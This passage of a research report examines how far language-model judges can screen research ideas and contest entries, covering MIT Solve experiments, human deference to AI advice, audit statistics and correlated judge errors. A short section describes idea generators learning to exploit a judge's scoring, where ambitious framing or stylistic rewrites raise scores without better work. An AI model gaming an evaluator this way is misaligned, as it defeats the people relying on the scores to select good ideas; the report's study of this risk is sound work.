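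Comparing proposals in pairs didn't help GPT-3.5, whose balanced accuracy ranged from 53 to 74 percent. It made 1,300 comparisons, comparing each possible pair within a contest only once, so the researchers could not cancel out any preference for the proposal shown first. They had already abandoned a test in which GPT-3.5 ranked six proposals at once, because its ranking closely followed the order in the prompt.

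The juries also gave novelty more weight than the crowd or GPT-3.5 did. Gimpel and colleagues estimated how each judge's scores for four qualities affected its decision. An extra point for novelty multiplied the odds of advancing a proposal by 3.5 for the jury and by 1.7 for the crowd and GPT-3.5. All three weighed presentation heavily. In the energy contest, an extra point for presentation multiplied the odds that the crowd would advance a proposal by more than 11, which suggests that people who can't judge the content rely on how well it is presented.

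### Giving human screeners a recommendation

A model can also advise people instead of replacing them. For *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues randomly selected 48 of the 531 entries to MIT Solve's 2024 contest on access to health care. The 228 screeners had two and a half minutes to pass or fail each entry. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI, a recommendation from GPT-4, or the same recommendation with written reasons.

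The 72 "experts" were 20 MIT Solve staff members and 52 of its reviewers and affiliates. They knew the contest but weren't necessarily specialists in health care. The other 156 screeners, called "community screeners," were students, most of them studying business at the University of Washington.

GPT-4 checked five criteria. Three were supposedly objective: whether the entry had at least a prototype, whether it addressed the challenge, and whether it relied on technology. The other two were subjective: whether the application was complete and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. For each criterion, the prompt included one entry from the previous year that had passed and one that had failed. An entry passed if GPT-4 gave it at least a 75 percent chance of meeting each criterion. The researchers chose this threshold because MIT Solve wanted to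 reject more than half the entries. GPT-4 recommended passing 20 of the 48.

Screeners without AI passed 68 percent of entries. They passed 62 percent when given an AI recommendation and 57 percent when also given reasons for it. Across both kinds, AI advice made screeners 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. The table shows how often their verdicts matched GPT-4's.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
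|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail on an objective criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Fail on a subjective criterion | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Advice moved the screeners towards GPT-4's verdict in every case, so they became stricter mainly because GPT-4 was stricter. Written reasons raised agreement by another 12 points, but only for subjective failures. Without AI, screeners had passed about three-quarters of these entries. In interviews, some said they passed entries when they saw no clear reason to reject them.

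Screeners who had not seen GPT-4's verdict disagreed with it on about four in ten of the entries it failed on the objective criteria. The terms "prototype" and "powered by technology" evidently leave some room for interpretation.

### Experts, novices and overrides

Experts followed the recommendations about as much as novices did. The estimated overall effects on the two groups differed by at most 3 percentage points, though the data are also compatible with differences of up to about 10 points. The main exception was entries that GPT-4 recommended passing. Compared with no AI, a recommendation with reasons raised the share of these entries that novices passed by about 16 points, and the share that experts passed by only 3. A recommendation alone raised the share by about 14 points for novices and 7 for experts, a difference that could be due to chance.

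MIT Solve describes the results differently. Its white paper *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* reports that novices benefited most, and Wagh and Hanna write in *The Future of Grant-Making* that experienced reviewers used the AI more selectively. Both claims could be true of the reviewers' consistency or of how they worked, but the experiment's main results show little difference between novices and experienced reviewers in how much the AI's advice influenced them.

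Lane and colleagues also studied when screeners overrode GPT-4, using mouse clicks as a rough measure of how closely a screener examined an entry. They report that when GPT-4 gave reasons for an objective failure, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override it. Their published coefficients support a weaker conclusion. On these entries, 2.7 times as many clicks was associated with a pass rate about 39 points lower among screeners without AI, but only about 11 points lower among screeners who saw reasons. The advice therefore had less influence on more active screeners, judged against equally active screeners who had no AI. But they were no more likely to override GPT-4 than less active screeners who saw the same reasons.

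### Did the advice improve the decisions?

Agreement with GPT-4 is only useful if GPT-4 is right. In a separate exercise, MIT Solve judges rated the same 48 entries on four qualities. The entries that a good group of screeners passes should have higher ratings than those it fails. The table shows that gap in points on the judges' scale, calculated from the published regression.

| Quality | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
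|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the challenge | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Innovativeness | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Feasibility | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Impact | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Both kinds of advice made the gap larger, so GPT-4 seems to have helped screeners pick the entries that the judges preferred. The effects of the two kinds differed too little to show which was better. Even the gains over screening without AI are less certain than they look, because the analysis appears to treat 3,002 decisions about only 48 entries as independent.

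Later versions of the study are more critical of the written reasons. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) reports that both AI groups did better than people alone, but that reasons made screeners follow GPT-4 more often without further improving their decisions. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that in the newest version, only recommendations without reasons improved decisions. Reasons led screeners to reject substantially more entries that an independent expert panel thought should advance, and made them less likely to overrule GPT-4 when it was wrong.

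The versions disagree about whether advice with reasons is better than no advice, but none shows that adding reasons improved the screening. One explanation is that screeners who read a fluent argument feel less need to check the entry. GPT-4 also writes its reasons and verdict as one piece of text, so the reasons can be persuasive even when the verdict is wrong, and they are not a record of how it reached the verdict. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) recommends leaving out the reasons when people screen ideas.

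### Seeing the verdict first

In this experiment, reviewers who saw a model's verdict before forming their own became better at picking the entries that the judges preferred, though their decisions took about as long as without AI. Seeing the verdict first also makes reviewers less independent, which matters most when a contest relies on several of them to catch one another's mistakes.

MIT Solve normally has two screeners judge each entry separately and discuss it only if they disagree. Suppose GPT-4 wrongly fails a good entry on a subjective criterion, and each screener agrees with it at the average rate for such entries. Without AI, the chance that both would reject the entry without discussing it is 0.24 × 0.24, or about 6 percent. It rises to about 19 percent if both see GPT-4's recommendation, and to about 31 percent if they also see its reasons.

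Several screeners suggested recording their own opinion before seeing GPT-4's. Lane and colleagues think this would encourage critical thinking but take more time and effort. The experiment didn't test it, so it is unclear how many people would stick to their first opinion after seeing a different verdict. *Innovating with Generative AI* suggests having a model write the strongest possible case for each idea before people score it, to offset reviewers' tendency to focus more on an idea's risks than on its potential.

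### Letting the model decide the clear cases

If people screen entries no faster with a model's advice, the model saves time only when it screens some entries on its own. MIT Solve used a model this way in 2025, when it received more than 2,900 applications. It estimates that staff would have needed over 190 hours to screen them all, or about four minutes each. Its new tool estimated each application's chance of advancing and sorted it into "pass", "fail" or "to review". Staff read only the last group, which halved the screening time.

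MIT Solve then had people check 80 of the applications that the tool had passed or failed, as it reports in *Did AI Get It Right?*. They agreed with the tool on 70. In eight of the ten disagreements, the tool had passed an application that people would have failed, which wastes some of the next reviewer's time but doesn't lose a good idea. In the other two, the tool had failed an application that people passed. When staff looked again, they decided that the tool had been right about one and had wrongly rejected the other, though they thought that application would not have reached the semi-finals anyway. MIT Solve was checking its own tool, and it doesn't say how many of the 80 were rejections, so the audit doesn't establish how often the tool wrongly rejects an application.

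The tool was better at judging whether an application should pass than at explaining its decisions. In 53 percent of the cases where the tool and the reviewers both failed an application, the reviewers thought at least one of the reasons the tool had selected was wrong. They considered 63 percent of its longer written explanations clear and accurate enough to send to applicants. MIT Solve has decided not to use the explanations for feedback yet.

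Most applications in the "to review" group were weak. Staff rejected between 59 and 73 percent of them, depending on the contest, and only 3 percent reached the semi-finals. MIT Solve is therefore considering letting the tool reject more applications automatically, which would save more time but remove human review from some borderline cases.

Research funders are trying similar systems. Stanford Impact Labs, in *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*, reports that AI could support decisions as good as its human reviewers' at a tenth of the cost. It receives just over 70 letters of interest a year, so its own records allow only a small test. The Spanish foundation La Caixa uses algorithms trained on successful applications from previous years. In the 2025 round of its biomedical programme, they flagged 122 of 714 applications as unlikely to succeed, according to Briefly's *When AI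 rejects your grant proposal*. *Innovating with Generative AI* recommends training systems on results such as sales or adoption instead, where they exist, so that the systems don't copy past panels' biases.

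## When can a model safely screen ideas?

Letting a model discard ideas saves an organisation reading time but loses some good ones. The number of good ideas lost depends on the model's accuracy and the share of the list it discards.

### A thousand ideas

Suppose that a laboratory has 1,000 ideas and wants to find the best 50. Each idea has a true quality, which nobody knows yet, and a score from a model judge. Put both on scales with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and suppose that they are jointly normal with a correlation of *r*:

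score = *r* × quality + √(1 − *r*²) × noise

where the noise also follows a standard bell curve. If the judge keeps every idea that scores above a cut-off *a*, an idea of quality *q* survives with probability

Φ( (*rq* − *a*) / √(1 − *r*²) )

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Averaging this probability over the best 5 percent of ideas gives the share of them that survive.

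Calculating the chance of keeping one typical top idea gives nearly the same answer. The best 50 ideas have an average quality of 2.06. If *r* is 0.35, the judge gives an idea of that quality an average score of 0.35 × 2.06, or 0.72, with a standard deviation of 0.94. Keeping only the top 20 percent of ideas sets the cut-off at 0.84, so the chance of keeping this idea is Φ((0.72 − 0.84)/0.94), or about 45 percent. Discarding only the bottom 30 percent sets the cut-off at −0.52, and the chance rises to Φ((0.72 + 0.52)/0.94), or about 91 percent.

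| What the judge keeps | Ideas left to read | Best 50 that survive, *r* = 0.35 | Best 50 that survive, *r* = 0.6 | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 20 percent | 200 | 45% (22) | 68% (34) | 20% (10) |
| Top half | 500 | 78% (39) | 93% (47) | 50% (25) |
| All but the bottom 30 percent | 700 | 91% (45) | 98% (49) | 70% (35) |

Using a model to remove weak ideas is safer than using it to pick the best ones. When the model's scores correlate with quality at *r* = 0.35, a very good idea typically scores just below the cut-off for the top fifth, so keeping only the top fifth would often exclude it. It would have to score far below its typical score to fall into the bottom 30 percent.

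The model's first 300 rejections include about 5 of the best 50 ideas, or 1.6 per 100 rejections. The next 500 include another 23, or 4.6 per 100. Random rejection would lose 5 per 100, so the model does barely better than chance through the middle of the list. Stopping at 300 rejections is safer but saves less work. At about four minutes per entry, MIT Solve's estimate for its own staff, rejecting 300 ideas saves 20 hours and rejecting 800 saves 53. Bell and colleagues' program for screening contest entries showed a similar pattern.

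The two correlations are roughly the highest that model judges reached with scientists in Bao and colleagues' study and with experts in Liu and colleagues'. Both measure agreement with people's opinions, so *r* could be much lower if "quality" means how an idea turns out. In the execution study, *r* was 0.17 for human reviewers' early effectiveness scores for AI ideas. At that level, a judge that discarded the 30 percent of ideas it rated lowest would lose about 9 of the best 50, compared with 15 for random rejection.

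### Testing the judge on local ideas

An organisation doesn't know *r* for its own ideas until it tests the judge on them, and for that it first needs to define a good idea. It could mean one that its reviewers would shortlist, or one that works when someone tries it. Si and colleagues argue for something like the second, since a good idea should lead to better research and not merely look novel. Experts and models can still apply the same written definition differently, as they did in RQ-Bench.

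Experts then rate a random sample of the organisation's ideas without seeing the model's scores, one another's ratings or the proposers' names. A sample of 100 is enough for a rough estimate of overall agreement, but it gives little information about how often the model rejects good ideas. If 5 percent of ideas are good, the sample contains about five good ones. Even if the model keeps all five, it could be rejecting 45 percent of good ideas overall, because a model with that rejection rate would still keep all five about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ = 0.05). To lower this upper limit to 10 percent, the model would have to keep all of 29 good ideas, and finding 29 would take a random sample of about 580.

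Adding winners from earlier years is an easier way to get enough good ideas to test the model. But the model's training data may include information about published winners, and testing on winners doesn't show how the model rates good ideas that past panels overlooked.

The organisation should set the cut-off on one part of the sample and test it on another. Suppose the first part contains ten good ideas and the organisation places the cut-off just below the lowest-scoring one. The judge then rejects none of the ten, but only because the cut-off was set using their scores. A new good idea is equally likely to take any rank from first to eleventh when added to those ten, so it has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring below them all. The organisation should therefore expect to lose about 9 percent of new good ideas.

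The test should also include several reasonable versions of the prompt, since adding one sentence can change many of a judge's verdicts. If an idea fails under one wording and passes under another, a person should read it.

### Auditing the rejects

Once the judge is in use, people need to read a random sample of the ideas it rejects. Suppose they read 100 of 300 rejected ideas and find no good ones. If 3 percent of the rejects were good, a sample of 100 would contain none about 5 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048), so 3 percent is a rough 95 percent upper bound on the share of rejects that are good. The 300 rejects could therefore include up to 9 good ideas, nearly a fifth of the best 50. A more exact calculation, which accounts for the sample being a third of the rejects, lowers the bound to 7.

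A clean audit is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The judge with a correlation of 0.35 would reject about five of the best ideas, and an audit of 100 of its 300 rejects would miss all five about 13 percent of the time. To show with 95 percent confidence that the judge had lost no more than two, people would have to read about 190 of the rejects, which would take most of the time saved. MIT Solve's small audit of its own tool has the same limitation. Combining several rounds makes audits more informative, provided the judge, prompt and kind of ideas stay the same.

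All of this assumes that the people reading the rejects recognise the good ideas among them. If they miss half of the good ones, the true upper limit is about twice as high.

### When can a model replace one rater?

An organisation that already has several people rate each idea may want a model to replace one of them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a procedure for deciding whether the model can. The procedure requires at least three human raters and between 50 and 100 items.

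The test sets aside one rater at a time. For each idea, it measures how close the model's rating is to the remaining raters' ratings, and how close the absent rater's is. It then calculates two shares: how often the model is at least as close as the person, and how often the person is at least as close as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats that person if a statistical test supports

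model's share > person's share − ε

The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of the model's ratings. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for online workers. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters after a correction for running several tests.

Suppose the model is at least as close as one expert on 74 of 100 ideas, and the expert is at least as close as the model on 78. The expert is 4 points ahead, but this is far enough within the test's 20-point allowance that the model would normally count as the winner. The test accepts a model that is somewhat worse than the person it replaces because the model is so much cheaper.

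Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten collections of ratings. At least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompting, but the results varied even within a task. On pictures of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on colour but had difficulty with shape.

The original test requires the same people to rate the same items, which is rare in a large contest. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove that requirement. Their test repeatedly draws a random set of ideas and three human ratings for each, replaces one of the three with the model's rating, and compares the agreement within the two panels. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha and allow a loss of

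margin = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

The model passes if the loss in agreement is within the margin in at least 95 percent of the repeated draws. For example, if the human agreement is 0.40, the margin is 0.06, so the panel that includes the model must score above 0.34 that often.

In a test of 18 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 35 percent of the combinations of model and task passed with a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, and 47 percent passed when each model used its best prompt. No model passed on one task about persuasion. The tasks included rating summaries, irony and moral judgements, so the results can't be applied directly to research ideas.

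Omar and colleagues recommend the test only if human agreement is at least 0.2, because in their simulations a model that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1. Reviewers of untested research ideas may not agree that well. The test also can't detect mistakes the model shares with the human raters, and it can hide a minority's disagreement. On a set of safety ratings, four models passed with the whole pool of raters, but only one passed within each of 13 demographic groups.

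Neither test is enough to justify letting a model screen ideas alone. In a sample of 100 ideas with five good ones, a model could misjudge all five and change the overall result by only about 5 points, well within the allowance for experts. Passing is a reason to use the model as one rater on a panel whose other members can outvote it.

### Making a few human ratings go further

A model's ratings can be useful even when they are not good enough to replace anyone's. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats human ratings as the target and the model's ratings as auxiliary data. The model rates all *N* ideas, and people rate a random sample of *n*. In the simplest case, the estimate of the average human rating is

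estimate = model's average over all ideas + average of (human − model) over the sample

Suppose the model gives 1,000 ideas an average rating of 6.5, and people rate a sample of those ideas 1.2 points lower on average than the model does. The estimated average human rating for all 1,000 ideas is then 5.3. Subtracting the 1.2 points corrects for the model's higher ratings. Because the organisation chose the sample at random, the estimate is valid even if the model predicts individual ratings badly, though a model that predicts them better makes the estimate more precise.

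Kim's variance formula shows how many human ratings the model saves. Let *n*\* be the number that would give the desired precision without a model, and let *R*² be the squared correlation between the human ratings and the predictions based on the model's ratings. Rearranging the formula gives

*n* = *N*(1 − *R*²) / (*N*/*n*\* − *R*²)

In Kim's example, *n*\* is 200 and *R*² is 0.70. If the model rates 2,000 items, people need to rate only 65. Having the model rate more items helps less and less, because human ratings still have to supply what the model can't predict. The number of items people rate, *n*, can't fall below *n*\*(1 − *R*²), which is 60 here.

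For the laboratory's 1,000 ideas, a correlation of 0.6 between the model's ratings and human ratings means an *R*² of 0.36, and 138 human ratings combined with the model's give the same precision as 200 human ratings alone. With a correlation of 0.35, the laboratory needs 180. A weak judge therefore saves few human ratings, but the laboratory knows how much it helps.

People can also concentrate on the kinds of ideas that the model predicts poorly. In another of Kim's examples, the model predicts half of 1,000 items with an *R*² of 0.8 and the other half with an *R*² of 0.3. The design that needs the fewest ratings has people rate 33 items from the first half and 61 from the second, a total of 94. By the same formula, sampling both halves equally would take about 101. The organisation has to estimate *R*² from a pilot study, and if that estimate is too high, it will collect too few human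 ratings.

Kim's correction estimates averages and shares, such as whether one call for proposals attracted better ideas than another. Artiles and colleagues used model judges for a similar purpose because comparing their idea generators took thousands of judgements and they could not recruit enough experts. An error on one idea has little effect on an average. However, Kim's correction doesn't identify which unread ideas are good, so it can't justify rejecting a particular one.

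### How a tested judge becomes unsafe

**The source of the ideas changes.** Suppose that an organisation tests a judge on entries that people wrote alone. The next year, half of the entrants write with AI, and the judge scores their entries half a standard deviation higher than unaided ones of the same quality. If the organisation still discards the bottom 30 percent, it will discard 39 percent of the unaided entries and 21 percent of the assisted ones. With *r* at 0.35, it will lose about 14 percent of the very good unaided ideas and 6 percent of the very good assisted ones. The overall rejection rate is still 30 percent, so the organisation will see the difference only if it audits the two kinds of entry separately. A new version of the judge model can cause a similar shift.

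**People or programs adapt to the judge.** If a generator proposes 100 ideas and submits the one that the judge scores highest, that idea will typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If the correlation between scores and quality (*r*) is 0.35, the idea's expected quality is only 0.35 × 2.5, or about 0.9, standard deviations above average, and the rest of its advantage in score comes from the judge's error.

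That calculation assumes that the generator benefits only from lucky errors. If it learns what the judge rates highly, the correlation can fall. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes this as a form of Goodhart's law and argues that, under enough pressure, a system will satisfy a learnable signal instead of the real goal if that is easier. It recommends treating the judge's verdict as one input among several and letting fixed checks make the final decision. An organiser can use fixed checks to test whether an entry is within budget or cites papers that exist, but not whether the idea is original.

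*HindSight* (2026) scored generated ideas by comparing them with research that appeared later. The ideas that a model judge rated as more novel tended to score worse. The paper attributes this to judges rewarding ambitious framing, while technically grounded ideas can look incremental. The measure favours ideas that resemble later papers, so it may undervalue very original ones. Still, the result is a reason not to train an idea generator on a judge's novelty scores alone, because the generator might learn to produce ambitious framing.

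Rewriting can also raise scores without improving the work. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) describes an experiment by Baumann and colleagues on 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 submissions. AI reviewers gave the papers higher scores after an automated rewrite that changed mostly style and added no new experiments. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) warns that if review tools reward visible signs of rigour, researchers will over time put more effort into those signs and less into theory and exploratory work.

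When claims can be checked, they can be selected by testing instead of by ratings. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) uses hypotheses about two benchmarks whose complete results are in a table. A set of hypotheses gets a positive score only if more of them are true than a panel of other models, calibrated against the table, predicted. Few research ideas come with such a table, but a laboratory could run inexpensive tests on some of the ideas its judge model rates highest before using that model's ratings to guide an idea generator.

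**Different models often make the same mistakes**, so requiring three to agree before rejecting an idea is less cautious than it sounds. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses with trusted labels. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the earlier formula for judges with correlated errors, averaging the three models' judgments reduces error only as much as averaging about 1.4 independent judges would.

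Suppose two judges each wrongly reject 8 percent of good ideas. If their errors were independent, they would both reject a good idea about 0.6 percent of the time. If their errors had a correlation of 0.56, they would both reject it about 4.8 percent of the time, so requiring both judges to reject an idea would prevent fewer than half of the first judge's false rejections.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same problem in a larger panel. Nine models from seven families judged how one sentence related to another, and their votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all have been wrong together. Neither study used research ideas, so the exact figures may differ for them. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set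 of trusted examples to find the judges' shared errors. They also found that adding weaker open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the majority's accuracy only from 90 to 91.5 percent. The three leading models from different companies still did better on their own, at 93 percent.

**A biased judge can discard many of the best unusual ideas.** The calculation for 1,000 ideas assumed that the judge makes the same kind of errors on every idea. Suppose instead that the judge scores unusual ideas one standard deviation too low, and that ten of the best 50 ideas are unusual. With *r* at 0.6, discarding the bottom 30 percent loses 18 percent of the unusual top ideas and 2 percent of the other top ideas. With *r* at 0.35, it loses 40 percent and 9 percent. If unusual ideas are a small part of the whole list, this bias will be hard to detect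 from the overall correlation.

The damage grows when many organisations use the same model. If three funders each wrongly reject 20 percent of good unusual ideas, and their errors are independent, fewer than 1 percent of those ideas are rejected by all three (0.2³ = 0.008). That share rises to about 20 percent if all three use the same model in the same way. An organisation can limit its own losses by auditing rejected unusual ideas separately and by letting a few rejected ideas through at random.

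### Useful feedback and sound selection

The strongest recent result in favour of AI reviewers concerns feedback. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of 124 manuscripts with 134 reviews of the same manuscripts by outside experts. The manuscripts came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to help academics improve their drafts before submission. Most of the manuscripts' authors who answered a survey rated the expert reviews highly.

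GPT-5.5 then compared each human review with the AI review of the same paper (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). It judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. With a tailored prompt and web search, Claude's reviews won all 132 pairs that had a winner. Three former journal editors, who didn't know which reviews came from AI, chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements.

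The AI reviews were also more accurate. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports an audit of the claims in the human reviews and in the AI reviews that Claude wrote without web access. The audit found 57 errors in 1,039 assessments (5 percent) for the AI reviews and 152 in 956 (16 percent) for the human reviews.

*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects other researchers' objections. Nearly all the papers were quantitative, a model had generated the categories for comparing the reviews, and the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. According to EconoTimes, the editors also had not read the manuscripts, so they could tell which review looked more thorough and helpful, but not always which was right. The audit of errors partly addresses this concern, as does a check in which GPT-5.5 was given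 the full manuscript and still chose the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

Even if all these results hold, the study provides no evidence that a model can choose between papers, because each comparison was between two reviews of the same paper. A model could write excellent comments on every paper and still rank the papers badly. The service had told its human reviewers not to focus on whether a paper met a particular journal's standard, and King and Worthington didn't evaluate acceptance decisions or measure whether authors improved their papers.

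A model's mistakes do less harm when it gives feedback than when it screens ideas. An author can ignore two wrong comments out of ten, but an applicant usually can't correct a mistaken rejection. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts that AI may now be better at helping authors, but wants an accountable editor to decide what a field should read.

Other studies come closer to selection. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) describes the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which its developers calibrated on reviews from ICLR 2025. The system's scores agree with a human reviewer's about as well as two human reviewers' scores agree with each other. That supports using such a system as one reviewer on a panel for finished machine learning papers, but an untested idea gives a model much less to check.

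Using the same model for feedback and selection can undermine the selection. King and Worthington suggest that journals could publish an official review prompt so authors can revise their papers against it before submission. According to Turner, the editor would then see a second AI review with a private prompt. The private prompt makes it harder for authors to tailor their papers to the second review, but if both reviews come from the same model, they will probably share many blind spots.

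### Choosing a role for the model

Sorting the reading queue by a model's scores is often the easiest way to use them without automatically rejecting anything. If people read the laboratory's 1,000 ideas in the order given by a judge with a correlation of 0.35, the first 200 will include about 22 of the best 50, compared with 10 in a random order. They lose nothing if they read all 1,000, but if they usually stop after 200, they are in effect using the judge's scores to reject the other 800. Mixing some unmarked low-scoring ideas into the first part of the queue shows what the judge underrates and discourages readers from assuming that whatever comes first is good.

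Adding a model to a panel is safer than replacing someone with it, because all the human judgements remain. It is most useful if the model detects different things from the people. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found that AI critiques of papers don't consistently match the substantive concerns of human reviewers but can cover additional points. An organiser can also use the model only to pick out rejected ideas that it scores highly, which someone then reads again. Used this way, the model can't cause a false rejection, but it does create some extra reading.

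| Role | Conditions for using a model | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Giving feedback | People have checked a sample of its comments for errors; the person who proposed the idea is free to ignore them; a different process selects the ideas | People start to write for the model |
| Sorting the queue | Its order finds good ideas sooner than a random one; people read to the end, or regularly sample the part they skip | Stopping early turns the order into a rejection |
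| Adding a rater | People record their own ratings first; the model's errors differ from theirs; it can trigger a second reading but not a rejection | Extra reading, or people deferring to the model |
| Replacing one rater | It passes a replacement test on local ideas; human agreement is at least 0.2; other people still rate every idea | It repeats the panel's shared mistakes or removes a minority view |
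| Discarding the weakest ideas | The cut-off is low and has passed a test on separate ideas that included enough good ones; people audit random rejects every round and unusual ones separately; the organisation repeats the test when the model, the prompt or the source of ideas changes | Nobody sees a good idea again |
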